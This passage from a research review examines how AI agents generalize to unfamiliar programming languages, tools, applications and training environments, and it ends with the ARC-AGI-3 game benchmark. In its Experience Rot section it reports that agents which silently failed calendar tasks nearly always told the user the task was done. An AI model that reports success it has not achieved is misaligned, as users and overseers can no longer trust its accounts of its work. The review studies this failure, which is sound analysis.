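A sceptic could say that the agents avoided the unfamiliar language. Once the generator works, the agent works mostly in Python, and Brainfuck appears only in a few small functions. The method also isn't new, since every compiler translates one language into another, and enthusiasts have published compilers that produce Brainfuck. In Chollet's terms, the generalization difficulty was lower than the strange symbols make it seem, because much of the solution followed from what the agent already knew.

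Arguably, a skilled programmer would also use a generator, since hardly anyone writes machine code by hand and choosing a better tool is part of the skill. The agent still has to understand the new language precisely, because a mistake in one small function recurs throughout the generated program. Kimi K2.5 solved 79 of the 80 problems in Python but only four in Brainfuck, even though it could write a generator, so skill in Python isn't enough. The failure of the written advice also suggests that the hard part was making the generator work rather than thinking of it.

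The defender's reading seems right for the claim that an agent can write working programs in an unfamiliar language when it has an interpreter and a familiar language to work from. That ability is much of what a company with its own internal language would want. Which language the agent thinks in doesn't matter for this claim.

The sceptic's interpretation matters if the claim is that the agent has become fluent in the new language. The relevant scores for that claim are those for writing the language directly, which are much lower. Even when writing directly, the agents solved far more than the five Brainfuck problems that the best model solved without tools, so they could do more than translate from Python.

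Neither reading supports the claim that an agent would do as well without a familiar route. The KernelCraft agents, for example, had no tool for running Python. The route also works so well here partly because the tests check only correctness. A 24,500-character program for adding two numbers would be useless in Hume's puzzles, which reward using the fewest instructions, or in a codebase that people have to maintain.

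### Awkward languages and public manuals

Setting the same problem in two languages keeps the algorithm fixed, but not the amount of work. Adding two numbers takes one line of Python. In Brainfuck, the program has to read the digits one at a time, handle minus signs and carry digits from cell to cell, which would be laborious even for an expert. The gap between an agent's Python and Brainfuck scores therefore reflects both its unfamiliarity with Brainfuck and the awkwardness of the language.

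Sharma and Chopra reply that difficulty alone can't explain the collapse, since AI systems have solved olympiad problems and open problems in mathematics. This isn't convincing, because being able to solve hard problems in a familiar notation doesn't make an awkward notation easy. They also report that one of them solved most of the problems in all five languages using only the documentation in the prompt. This is better evidence that the tasks are feasible, but they didn't measure how other people would do. One of their sample solutions also looks doubtful, because it contains the Shakespeare line "You are 72", which the later study's language guide gives as an example of invalid code. GPT-5.4's near-perfect score is the best evidence that the problems are solvable in the four languages it used.

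Among languages this rare, how awkward a language is to write seems to matter more than how much public code it has. Brainfuck has the most labelled projects of the four, about 16 times as many as Whitespace, but all six agents did worse in it than in Whitespace. Five of the six did worse in it than in Shakespeare, which has the fewest. Brainfuck also ranks first and Shakespeare last in a separate count by file type.

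The languages date from between 1993 and 2003, and all have public descriptions and interpreters. Loyola Marymount University's *Esoteric Languages* course notes cover several of them. The agents' prompts also listed the commands, useful patterns and common mistakes. The languages are on the third rung of the ladder of novelty, a new family with public documentation. Sharma and colleagues accept that they can't rule out earlier exposure, and claim only that public code is scarce.

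So the high scores don't show that an agent can learn a language from nothing. This objection applies less to the effect of banning generators, because the same model, with the same prior knowledge, was tested with and without the ban.

A practical language with little public code would be less awkward to use. *Bridging the Knowledge Void* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studies how models can learn such a language, Cangjie, while working on a task instead of through further training. An invented language would give the tester more control. Sharma and Chopra suggest making one with syntax about as complex as a familiar language's and varying how much of it models see in training. If scores rose steadily with exposure, familiarity would be the cause. If they stayed low even after plenty of exposure, the language itself would probably be the obstacle.

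## New tools and applications in AgentGym2 and GauntletBench

An unfamiliar tool is usually much easier to use than an unfamiliar programming language, because it comes with a name, a description and a list of the arguments it accepts. An agent that has used one weather service can often use another after reading a few lines of its description. An agent can therefore use a tool that never appeared in its training while generalizing very little.

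Qin and colleagues allowed for this in ToolLLM (2023), a project that trained a language model to call thousands of public web services. They tested the model on new instructions for tools it had trained with, on new tools from the same categories, and on tools from categories missing from the training. If the training includes one weather service, a different weather service counts as an unseen tool, but this is only the second level of novelty. Even a tool from a new category may have been familiar to the model from pretraining, because the services were on a public marketplace. Mind2Web, an early test of web agents, similarly used websites and subject areas missing from the agent's training, according to *OSUniverse* (2025).

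*AI Agents That Matter* argues that what testers should hold out depends on how general the agent is meant to be. If the agent is for one website, testers can hold out tasks on that site, but to support a claim about websites in general, they must hold out whole websites. Two benchmarks from 2026 try to test agents on more than a new tool of a known type. AgentGym2 leaves agents to find some of their tools, and GauntletBench tests them in professional applications that other benchmarks rarely cover.

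### Finding tools in AgentGym2

Most benchmarks give the agent the tools it needs and describe the task accurately. *AgentGym2* (Xi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) removes some of this help. The benchmark has 437 tasks in 27 domains. The agent starts with 27 general tools for searching and browsing the web, reading files, interpreting images and sound, and running code, and it can look for more specialized ones anywhere on the internet.

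The tasks fall into three groups:

- Tool use (182 tasks). In 57 of them the agent has to discover a specialized online tool. In the other 125 it has to combine tools, often to get at information inside attached files.
- Data analysis (57 tasks). The agent has to clean a messy dataset before analysing it.
- Deep search (198 tasks). The agent has to identify something from a vague description, and in 84 tasks the description also contains false details, as when someone half remembers a cartoon.

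In one tool-use task, the agent must collect all of China's annual GDP figures, build a statistical model that forecasts GDP for 2023, and report the error of that forecast. The request doesn't mention the World Bank's online data service. The agent has to think to look for such a service, work out how to get the figures from it, and write code to analyse them.

Each model attempted every task three times, with up to 100 rounds per attempt. GPT-5 succeeded in 46.15% of its attempts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 37.17% and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 20.67%. GPT-5 solved 65.68% of the tasks at least once, so many of its failures were on tasks it solved in another attempt. GPT-5 was almost a year old when the paper appeared in July 2026, so these scores are a poor guide to current agents.

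The tools that agents have to discover are not new to the models in any strong sense. To collect these tasks, Xi and colleagues asked ten volunteers when they had recently used an online service for a particular job, and gave WolframAlpha, a website that solves mathematical problems, as an example. WolframAlpha and the World Bank's data service are much older than any of the models, and people have written about both for years. The tasks test whether an agent realizes that a better tool exists, finds it and uses it properly. This is a useful test, but it reaches at most the third rung of the ladder, a new family with public documentation.

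A further weakness of the data analysis tasks is that a model may have been trained on files for reproducing the analyses. The tasks come from sites such as GitHub and Kaggle, a platform for data scientists, and the team preferred datasets that came with such files. The team blocked the relevant websites during the tests, but a model could still use what it learned in training.

### How much of the difficulty is novelty

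To find out what made the tasks hard, Xi and colleagues ran easier versions of some of them. They supplied the specialized tools in advance, gave the agent the information it would otherwise have to find in files, or removed the false details from the request. The table shows the share of successful attempts.

| What the easier version changed | GPT-5, easier | GPT-5, original | Gemini 2.5 Pro, easier | Gemini 2.5 Pro, original |
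|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplied the tools | 53.57% | 46.78% | 33.33% | 26.90% |
| Supplied the information from files | 61.67% | 49.60% | 33.33% | 18.67% |
| Removed the false details | 48.15% | 40.74% | 27.78% | 25.00% |

Only the first row concerns unfamiliar tools, and its gaps are about half as large as those for hidden information. Even with the right tools, GPT-5 failed in 46% of its attempts, so most of its difficulty seems to come from something other than the tools.

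The gaps are less certain than they appear in the table, because the easier and original versions don't always cover the same tasks. GPT-5's 46.78% is 80 successes in 171 attempts, or three attempts at each of the 57 discovery tasks. No whole number of successes in 171 attempts gives 53.57%, so the easier version must have covered a different number of tasks. The figures for hidden information have the same problem, so part of both gaps could come from the choice of tasks. The figures for false details fit a common set of 36 tasks, but GPT-5's drop would then be only eight fewer successes in 108 attempts, which could be chance.

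The types of failure also suggest that unfamiliar tools were not the main problem, because an agent could make the most common mistakes with tools it knew well. Xi and colleagues had GPT-5 sort the failures into categories. In the tool-use tasks, the most common category (24.7%) was trusting prior knowledge instead of looking for a tool to check it, although the prompt told every agent not to be overconfident in its knowledge. In deep search, it was giving up too early (35.2%), and in data analysis it was misreading the instructions (27.0%).

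Agents that found the specialized tools more often also scored higher, and Xi and colleagues conclude that finding these tools is a prerequisite for success. That may be true, but the correlation alone doesn't show it, because a stronger model would probably be better at finding tools and at everything else.

*ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) separated novelty from noise more cleanly by disturbing one stage of a tool call at a time. Some of its 15,456 test cases changed the tools' names and descriptions. Others made the user's request vague or contradictory, made the tool's output misleading or incomplete, or simulated faults such as a timeout. Across seven models, disturbing the output did the most damage. This supports the view that noise hurts agents more than a new interface does. But there is no common scale for the two, and a sufficiently strange interface might do more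 harm than a slightly misleading result.

An agent can also leave a new tool unused even when it doesn't have to search for it. *ToolAnchor* (2026) gave three image tools to Tongyi DeepResearch, an agent trained for text-based research. On 100 tasks, the agent averaged 24.18 web searches per task, compared with 7.50 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5.14 for a general-purpose Qwen model of the same size. It used the image tools less than either model. The likely cause is a habit from training on a fixed set of tools, although the models also differ in other ways.

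### GauntletBench and less familiar applications

Vysotskyi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Running the Gauntlet*, changed the application instead of hiding the tools. Their benchmark, GauntletBench, has 100 tasks in five web-based professional applications: a video editor, a program for building automated workflows, a 3D modeller, a flight analyser and a circuit designer. They argue that existing benchmarks now reveal little about agents' limits because they mostly use popular applications and fairly simple tasks, on which agents score very highly.

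The best agent succeeded on 19.1% of the tasks, while people who weren't experts succeeded on more than 80%. The human result shows that the tasks can be done without professional training.

Agents do far better with everyday software. OSWorld has 369 tasks on Ubuntu and Windows that involve desktop programs, files and web browsing. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which reproduces official results for a revised version of OSWorld, listed Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% in August and the best agent at 90.2%.

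The difference between 90% and 19% may reflect more than unfamiliar software, because Vysotskyi and colleagues also designed their tasks around three abilities that they thought other benchmarks neglected, which they call temporal perception, graphical understanding and 3D reasoning. They attribute the low scores to weaknesses in these abilities and in generalization, but the overall score doesn't show how much each contributed.

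Each of these abilities could fail even in software that an agent knows well. Temporal perception means following what happens when, such as finding the right moment to cut a video. An agent that receives only occasional screenshots could miss that moment in any video player. Graphical understanding would include seeing which parts of a circuit diagram a line connects. An agent that loses track of where two lines cross will wire the circuit wrongly, even if it knows the menus. 3D reasoning means working out the shape and position of objects from a flat picture. An agent that misjudges depth will misplace a block in any modelling program.

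The comparison with people has the same ambiguity. The non-experts may never have used a circuit designer, but they have spent their whole lives judging depth and following movement. In Chollet's terms, they started with much stronger priors than the agents for the visual part of the task. Their success shows that people can do these tasks without professional experience, but not that they learn new software faster than agents do.

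A tester could separate the explanations by giving the agent the circuit as a written list of components and connections, with the same application and task. If the agent then succeeded, its problem would have been seeing the circuit rather than learning the program. A second test could use a popular application with a task that is just as visually demanding. If the agent failed there too, unfamiliarity could hardly be the main cause.

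The low score on GauntletBench is harder to interpret than a high one would be, because an agent could score low either by seeing poorly or by failing to find its way around the applications. To score high, it would have to do both well.

### Changing a tool's name and keeping its function

Testers can also measure the effect of unfamiliarity by keeping the task the same and changing only how the tool is presented, much as Chen and colleagues disguised code repositories. *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) gives typical rules for this. A tester renames the tool, rewords its description, renames its arguments, or does all three and also shuffles the arguments. The paper calls these conditions "out-of-distribution", but that overstates the change, because the tool still does exactly what it did before.

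The paper also adds tools with confusingly similar names. For example, `get_rate` returns the exchange rate between two currencies on a given date, and `get_rate_forecast` returns the expected future trend. Their descriptions partly overlap. An agent that chooses a tool by the familiar first part of its name could return a forecast when the user wants last Tuesday's rate.

*Live API-Bench* (2025) replaced each tool's name with "func" and a number but kept the descriptions. The agents did slightly worse on one dataset and failed badly on two others. They evidently relied heavily on the names, even though they could read the descriptions. But as with the disguised repositories, some of the loss may have occurred because the new names were less informative, rather than because they were unfamiliar.

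The labels used in a new environment can affect how well an agent performs. In *Lomekwi* (2026), a study of how agents discover tools, Claude Opus played 40 episodes of a game with each of three sets of labels, in otherwise identical worlds. Pronounceable nonsense words such as "mifkand" were harmful because they prompted the model to imagine a fantasy game. In one episode, it made up a hint about fusing three objects into a "masterglyph", then invented a "wardbane" to destroy another thing that didn't exist. Random strings such as 5GOSZE6r avoided these associations, but the model couldn't handle them reliably. Single letters worked best. A tester who had tried only the nonsense words might have concluded that the model was bad at discovering tools.

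*Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (2025) found that some edits to a tool's description led GPT-4.1 and the small model Qwen2.5-7B to use the tool up to ten times as often, although its function stayed the same. How readily an agent adopts a new tool may therefore depend on how the tester described it.

### Changing what a tool does

The studies above gave familiar functions unfamiliar labels. A familiar label with a new meaning can be a worse problem for an agent, because nothing prompts the agent to check its meaning.

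*Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a small calendar, a task list and a mail client. Each had two versions that differed in one detail. A field might have a different name, or a number might have the same range but a different meaning. If an agent made a request written for the other version, the service replied that it had accepted the request and gave no error. The agent could always check the outcome with tools in each service that displayed the stored data in plain words.

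A familiar label can mislead an agent, as the numbering of months shows. If a user asks for a date in March, an agent naturally sends the number 3. That is correct if the service counts January as 1, but if it counts January as 0, as some programming languages do, 3 means April. The tool's definition looks the same in both versions, and in this part of the experiment the documentation gave only the permitted range. Agents that had never used the service succeeded every time when January was 1, but only 40% of the time when it was 0. They had no earlier task to copy, so their assumption that January was 1 must have come from training. Those that succeeded when January was 0 presumably looked at the stored date and corrected it.

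An agent's own recent experience can mislead it even more. In two runs, a user asked DeepSeek-V4-Flash to schedule a meeting with two participants. The current tool definition listed a field called `guests`. When the model was new to the calendar, it used that field and succeeded. In the other run, it had already scheduled a meeting on the older version, where the field was called `attendees`, and it used the old name again even though the new definition was in its context. The calendar ignored the unknown field and stored a meeting without participants, and the agent told the user that it had scheduled the event.

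Xu and colleagues ran six models through more than 12,000 such episodes. Some agents had no experience with the service, some had completed a task on the current version, and others had completed one on the other version. The table shows how often they succeeded at the final task.

| Documentation | No experience | Experience with the current version | Experience with the other version |
|---|---|---|---|
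| Complete | 88–100% | 100% | 26–49% |
| Gives only the range of a number | 63% | 100% | 23% |

With complete documentation, agents with no experience nearly always handled whichever version they got. This is good evidence that a new interface in a known category requires little generalization, at least when the documentation explains it. The experienced agents could presumably have understood the same documentation, but they hardly ever opened it, and at most 6% searched it before first trying to store something. In all but one of the 348 failed runs with complete documentation, the agent reported that it had done the task.

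The failures therefore come mainly from agents reusing what worked before. This habit helped the agents that wrote Brainfuck, but it causes failures when the environment changes without warning. A test won't reveal this weakness if the agent uses each tool only once or if the tools never change.

Xu and colleagues made the services silently accept outdated requests. An error message would probably have alerted many agents, but silent acceptance is realistic, since four of five real services in earlier research they cite ignored a parameter they didn't recognize. The choice of models is a more important limitation, because several are fast, inexpensive versions, and the strongest current models may check more often. Telling the agents about the update barely helped. Having them check the stored result after each change worked, but it more than doubled the number of model calls.

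## Training in some environments and testing in others

In the calendar experiment, agents picked up a misleading habit from a single earlier task. Training can instil habits on a much larger scale. To measure this effect, researchers can train a model by reinforcement learning in an environment they choose and test it in other environments before and after the training. Unlike outsiders testing GPT-5.4 or Claude, they know what the last stage of training contained.

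Researchers usually don't know what pretraining contained. But the model has the same pretraining whether they test it before or after the last stage of training, so any change in its score must come from that stage or from chance.

The test environments may still be familiar to the models, because many of these experiments use simulators that were public for years before developers trained the models. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked general-purpose models to predict exactly how such simulators would respond to an action. Without seeing any examples, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 65% of the time in ALFWorld, a household simulated in text, and 59% of the time in WebShop, a simulated online shop. The ALFWorld prompt described the full starting state, which must have helped. Even so, "held-out" in these experiments means only that the environment was absent from the last stage of training.

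### A small average gain and one large loss

In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained two small open models, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, in one environment at a time. Besides WebShop and ALFWorld, they used SearchQA (answering questions with a search engine), TextCraft (making Minecraft items in a text game) and BabyAI (finding and moving objects on a grid).

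The held-in gain is the change in a model's score in the environment it was trained in, and the held-out gain is the average change in the other four. Held-in gains averaged 51 points for the 3B model and 41 for the 7B model, while held-out gains averaged 3.3 and 3.4. The first row of the table gives the 7B model's scores before training. The other rows show how many points each score changed after training in one environment, with held-in gains in bold.

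| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of them (score) | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | **+57.9** | +2.1 | +7.1 | −2.4 | +12.2 |
| SearchQA | +18.5 | **+14.9** | +1.6 | −9.8 | +13.3 |
| TextCraft | +9.7 | +1.0 | **+47.3** | +4.9 | +11.0 |
| ALFWorld | +5.7 | −1.6 | +2.5 | **+65.4** | +5.9 |
| BabyAI | −18.3 | −1.8 | +5.6 | +1.6 | **+21.8** |

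The models generalized much better to harder tasks in the same environment than to a new environment. When the 7B model trained only on WebShop's easier tasks, its score on the harder ones rose from 17.4 to 77.5.

The largest held-out gain came from training on SearchQA and testing on WebShop. The untrained model tended to paste the whole shopping request into the search bar, while the model trained on SearchQA searched for the key details. Searching for key details is useful in both environments, but training on WebShop raised the SearchQA score by only two points, so a shared skill doesn't guarantee transfer in both directions.

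Training in one environment can also make a model worse in others, which researchers call negative transfer. After training in BabyAI, the 7B model's WebShop score fell from 28.59 to 10.25. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step and WebShop doesn't, and Xi and colleagues think the model came to depend on the list.

That explanation is plausible, but it doesn't fit all the results. TextCraft and ALFWorld don't list the actions either, and the same model improved slightly in both. The 3B model's WebShop score rose after BabyAI training, from 15.30 to 28.36. The 7B model's loss is probably not a fluke, though, because adding BabyAI training to a 7B model already trained in TextCraft also lowered its WebShop score, from 38.30 to 23.00. Hiding the list of actions during BabyAI training would test the explanation directly.

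A 7B model trained in WebShop and then in BabyAI kept almost all of its WebShop score, which fell only from 86.50 to 86.38 after the BabyAI training. A developer can therefore prevent this kind of loss in an environment by including it in training, but can't do that for environments nobody anticipated.

### Which training environments preserve other abilities

In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) found that training in one environment usually lowered scores in the others, and looked for the training environments that lowered those scores least. They trained Llama-3.1-8B in WebShop, ALFWorld, SciWorld (a simulated science laboratory) or Sokoban (a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets without getting them stuck). They ran each experiment three times, from two different starting versions of the model. Of the 18 scores in environments the model had not trained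 in, 16 fell.

The two studies' results conflict even for the same pair of environments. Training in ALFWorld raised both Qwen models' WebShop scores by about six points but lowered one Llama version's WebShop success rate from 34.4% to 15.2%. Llama had almost no success in WebShop at first, so the team gave it a short round of WebShop training before the experiment. One possible explanation is that this new skill was easy to lose, while the Qwen models, which had no such preparation, had more to gain from any practice at acting in an environment.

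The next table covers the other Llama version, which had first learned from recorded attempts in every environment except Sokoban. The last column compares the sum of the success rates in the three held-out environments with the sum before training.

| Trained in | Characters of text per state | Steps per attempt | Held-out success kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | 91% |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | 86% |
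| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | 74% |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | 71% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that agents generalize better when the training environment gives them more to read at each step (information richness) and requires more complex planning, which they estimate from the number of steps. Realism seems to matter less, since training on an abstract puzzle preserved more performance in other environments than training in a simulated household did.

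The step count is a doubtful measure of planning because it assigns every failed attempt the maximum of 50 steps, so it depends heavily on how often the untrained agent fails. Ranking the four environments by the model's initial failure rate gives the same order, so the useful property might be difficulty. With only four environments, many other properties could fit the pattern. Liu and colleagues call the evidence "indicative rather than conclusive".

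Training in Sokoban also led to better results in SciWorld than training in ALFWorld did. The success rates were 13.0% and 10.0%, both below the 18.0% before training, and the Sokoban-trained model's rate fell to 9.7% after twice as much training. Sokoban's broader advantage held up better under the longer training. The model kept 82% of its held-out success, even though it had improved more in Sokoban than the other model had in ALFWorld. So the poor result from ALFWorld training isn't just a side effect of learning more.

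The team tested information richness directly by adding irrelevant text, such as a remark about the colour of a wall, to the states in half of the training attempts. Total held-out success was 6% to 33% higher than without the extra text. (The paper lists gains of up to 42.5%, but its own success rates don't support the higher figures.) Still, 14 of the 15 held-out scores were lower than before training.

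This is better evidence than the correlation, but the benefit may come from practice at ignoring distractions rather than from rich environments. One suggested addition to ALFWorld is a monitor that displays a random WebShop page. If the team used it in these runs, the training included part of a held-out environment.

Writing out reasoning before each action also made a large difference to how well a model generalized. One model trained in ALFWorld succeeded there slightly more often without reasoning (77%) than with it (73%). In WebShop, however, the version with reasoning succeeded 15.2% of the time and the version without it only 0.8%.

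### Are Sokoban, FrozenLake and Sudoku unseen?

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?*, describe Sokoban, FrozenLake and a small version of Sudoku as unseen environments. In FrozenLake, the player must cross slippery ice without falling into holes. "Unseen" can't refer to the games themselves, because any large collection of web text will include explanations of all three. Sokoban dates from the early 1980s, FrozenLake is a standard beginner's exercise in reinforcement learning, and newspapers print Sudoku every day.

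The label is based on perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely continuations. For a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights, Sokoban boards written as rows of symbols had a perplexity of 163.9, even though each square has only seven possible values, while ALFWorld's plain English descriptions had a perplexity of 6.0.

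This shows that the notation was unfamiliar, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they measured how familiar the text was. In one experiment, they changed the notation but kept the same Sokoban puzzles, adding the coordinates of the player, box and target to each board. Perplexity fell to 19.6, and the model's success rate after training rose from 25.6% to 52.7%. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, which the team didn't train on the games, solved 46% of the Sokoban puzzles, 69% of the FrozenLake ones and 62% of the Sudokus on the first attempt.

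The main results also come from models that trained and were then tested in the same game. They concern learning within an environment rather than transfer to another, and they use two measures of success:

- Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt succeeds.
- Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Here k is 8.

If a model solves a puzzle with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, pass@k for that puzzle is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that solves each of ten puzzles half the time has a pass@1 of 50% and a pass@8 of almost 100%. A model that always solves six of them and never solves the other four has 60% on both measures, so it is more reliable but can solve fewer puzzles.

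The 1.5-billion-weight model changed in much the same way in Sokoban and FrozenLake:

| Training | Sokoban pass@1 | Sokoban pass@8 | FrozenLake pass@1 | FrozenLake pass@8 | Sudoku pass@1 | Sudoku pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.3% | 47.3% | 17.2% | 49.2% | 1.6% | 11.3% |
| Reinforcement learning | 25.6% | 34.0% | 22.1% | 30.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| The same, with coordinates | 52.7% | 53.9% | 27.6% | 34.8% | 39.1% | 72.3% |
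| Prediction first, then the same with coordinates | 59.8% | 69.5% | 70.9% | 75.0% | 59.6% | 94.9% |

Chen and colleagues call the fall in pass@8 "exploration collapse" and attribute it to the unfamiliar states, because both measures rose in ALFWorld and WebShop. The results are less consistent than this explanation suggests. In Sokoban, pass@8 rose for two of the four models they trained. In FrozenLake, it fell for all four, and for the model in the table it fell even with coordinates, which had reduced the perplexity to 15.4. The slippery ice, which sometimes moves the player in an unintended direction, may be part of the reason. Each result comes from a single training run.

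The last row of the table shows the team's remedy. Before reinforcement learning, the model played the game and learned to describe the current state and predict the next one, using correct answers from the simulator. When the model learned from its own, often mistaken, descriptions instead, its pass@1 in Sokoban was only 39.2%. An accurate world model therefore seems to help, although the method needs a simulator that provides the true state.

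The study includes one small test of transfer between two grid puzzle games. Training on Sokoban did not improve results on FrozenLake. The trained model solved 15.9% of FrozenLake puzzles, compared with 17.2% for the untrained model, and pass@8 was 49.2% for both.

Pass@k would also help interpret the other experiments. Xi and colleagues report only average success, so their held-out gains could mean that a model solved new tasks or became more reliable on tasks it could already sometimes solve.

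### From office tasks to software engineering

Much larger models have shown transfer between kinds of work that look very different. Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, trained an open Qwen model with 122 billion weights on 363 office tasks, using tools that included spreadsheets, documents, calendars and web browsers. None of the tasks involved software engineering, but the model's success rate rose from 20.5% to 26.3% on SWE-bench Pro and from 44.9% to 47.7% on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks. On 40 held-out office tasks, it rose from 10.0% to 27.5%.

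The gain on SWE-bench Pro is about 42 of the 731 tasks, which is too many to attribute to luck on individual tasks. But the team did only one full training run, and another might have produced a different gain. They work at Surge AI, which supplies training data, so they have an interest in showing that such data is useful.

The office tasks were also closer to software work than they sound, because some used a terminal, as coding agents do. Before reinforcement learning, the model was trained to imitate 3,000 successful attempts by Kimi K2.6, a different model that had presumably trained on plenty of code. Some of what transferred may have been learned from those attempts, and the experiment can't separate the effects of imitation from those of reinforcement learning.

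Comparing the model's behaviour on all 731 tasks gives the best evidence of what changed. It ran a formal test in 73.3% of attempts, up from 37.5%. Its solutions added an average of 112 lines, down from 416, and it reread less of what it had already seen.

Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, hypothesize that the gain comes from four habits: choosing the right next goal, keeping track of the relevant facts, holding on to the original requirements and checking the result. In one coding task with an outdated test, the untrained model restored the behaviour it was supposed to change, while the trained model identified the test as outdated. The team looked for such examples among tasks that only the trained model solved, where they are easy to find, so the examples illustrate the explanation more than they support it.

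A second Surge AI experiment used Kimi K2.7 Code, an open model with a trillion weights. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, trained it on 1,700 coding tasks using only reinforcement learning, without having it imitate another model. Its scores rose on all six outside benchmarks. Four of these came out after the team had collected its training tasks, and two ran in harnesses that the training hadn't used. The pooled gain was 7.0 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.0 to 11.0.

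The results for the new harnesses are weaker evidence. In one case, another organization measured the score before training, and in the other, the model went from solving one of 20 tasks to solving five. Training and testing also differed less than in the office experiment, because all the tasks involved coding.

Mehta and colleagues conclude that the model learned "a way of finishing work" rather than new knowledge. Before training, its typical failed attempt on the DeepSWE benchmark already passed 86% of the tests for the requested feature. The training tasks included nothing about compression, but in one later task the trained model had to write a program to decompress files. It had no compressed files to test the program on, so it wrote a compressor first.

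### What carries over

Working habits are the best-supported explanation. They account for the gain from SearchQA to WebShop, and the increase in testing after office training is hard to explain without them. A habit can also do harm in a new setting, as dependence on BabyAI's list of actions may have done, and unwanted habits may spread as useful ones do.

The evidence on planning is weaker. Training in Sokoban and SciWorld preserved more of the model's other abilities, but nobody has varied planning complexity while keeping the rest of an environment the same. Training in Sokoban also didn't help in FrozenLake, as it should have if it taught a general ability to plan.

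Knowledge of one domain mostly seems not to transfer to others. A model trained in ALFWorld learns how to find and heat an apple, which is useless in a shop. Further training can also weaken knowledge that a model already has, though first training it on recorded attempts in that domain gives some protection. Training in Sokoban reduced a Llama model's success in WebShop by 56% without this preparation and by 11% with it. However, the recordings didn't cover Sokoban, and the prepared model lost more of its ability there than the unprepared one when trained in other environments.

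### From small models to frontier models

The exact gains and losses probably don't extend to frontier models. Going from 3 to 7 billion weights was enough to reverse the effect of BabyAI training on WebShop. Frontier models also start with much higher success rates, and a model that already searches sensibly and follows the required format can't gain much from learning to do so. Li and colleagues measured a success rate of 91% for GPT-5 in ALFWorld with no extra training, about what Qwen2.5-7B reached after training there. In SciWorld, GPT-5 succeeded 68% of the time, while Llama-3.1-8B had almost no success before training.

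Frontier developers also train on many environments together, whereas most of these experiments used one at a time. Training on many should make severe negative transfer less likely, because a habit that works in only one environment would lower the score in the others. But it also makes it harder to say which environments are held out.

The Surge AI results suggest that useful transfer continues in larger models, but the experiments differed from the small-model studies in more than model size. Surge AI's training tasks were more varied and closer to the test tasks. Surge AI also trained a small set of added weights instead of changing the whole model, which tends to preserve existing abilities.

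The comparison between held-in and held-out scores is more likely to apply elsewhere than any particular score. A frontier developer could make this comparison by leaving a whole family of environments out of a training run, testing on that family before and after the run, and publishing both scores and a list of what the run contained.

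## ARC-AGI-3 and games invented for the test

Because outsiders can't control which environments a company leaves out of a training run, they can instead invent new ones and keep them secret. The ARC Prize Foundation set up a game studio to do this, and the studio made 135 puzzle games for the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. In March 2026 the foundation published 25 of them and kept the other 110 secret. The best model that month scored 0.5% on a secret set of 55 games, and in September GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%.

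### How the games work

The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. On each turn, the player presses one of five keys, undoes the last move or clicks on a cell, though a game may allow only some of these actions. Nothing changes between turns, so fast reactions don't help. Nobody explains what the shapes are, what the keys do or how to win.

In ft09, one of the public games, the player clicks on tiles to change their colours. Small patterned tiles show which neighbouring tiles must match a reference colour and which must differ from it (Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026, *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*). Later levels add controls that change several tiles at once. The other games also start with an easy level that teaches the basic idea and build up to levels that combine several ideas.

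The designers wanted the games to depend on reasoning rather than acquired knowledge, so they used only what psychologists call core knowledge, which includes the ideas that objects persist and collide, that things fall, and that some objects pursue goals. They left out letters, numbers, pictures of real things and conventions such as green for "go". They also tested the levels with programs that played at random, aiming for no more than one win in 10,000 attempts. First levels could be easier. In the public game ls20, random play wins the first level once in 355 attempts.

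The foundation recruited 486 members of the public to try 414 candidate games at a testing centre in San Francisco. They played without instructions and had one attempt at each game, which typically took about seven minutes. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation considered it for the benchmark only if at least two of them completed every level. When the foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, it therefore means that each game was solved by some of the people who tried it. But OpenAI estimates from the official logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games by the benchmark's own measure.

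### Why the secret games differ from the public ones

The foundation's earlier benchmarks, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, consist of static puzzles. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The secret test puzzles resembled the public ones, so training a model on similar puzzles generated in bulk could raise its scores.

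The foundation believes that this happened, intentionally or not. As evidence, *ARC-AGI-3* quotes Gemini 3 Deep Think using the puzzles' colour code unprompted, writing "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" during a test on ARC-AGI-2. Nothing about the number 3 suggests green, so Gemini almost certainly learned the code in training. But ARC puzzles have been public since 2019, and a model could have picked up the code from web pages and other people's programs. The example doesn't show that Google generated lookalike puzzles, or how much the familiar format raised Gemini's score. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's report on its previous competition, concludes more broadly that models reason well only where their training gave them enough knowledge, and that this creates new kinds of contamination.

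The foundation divided the new games into three sets:

- 25 public games, which demonstrate the format.
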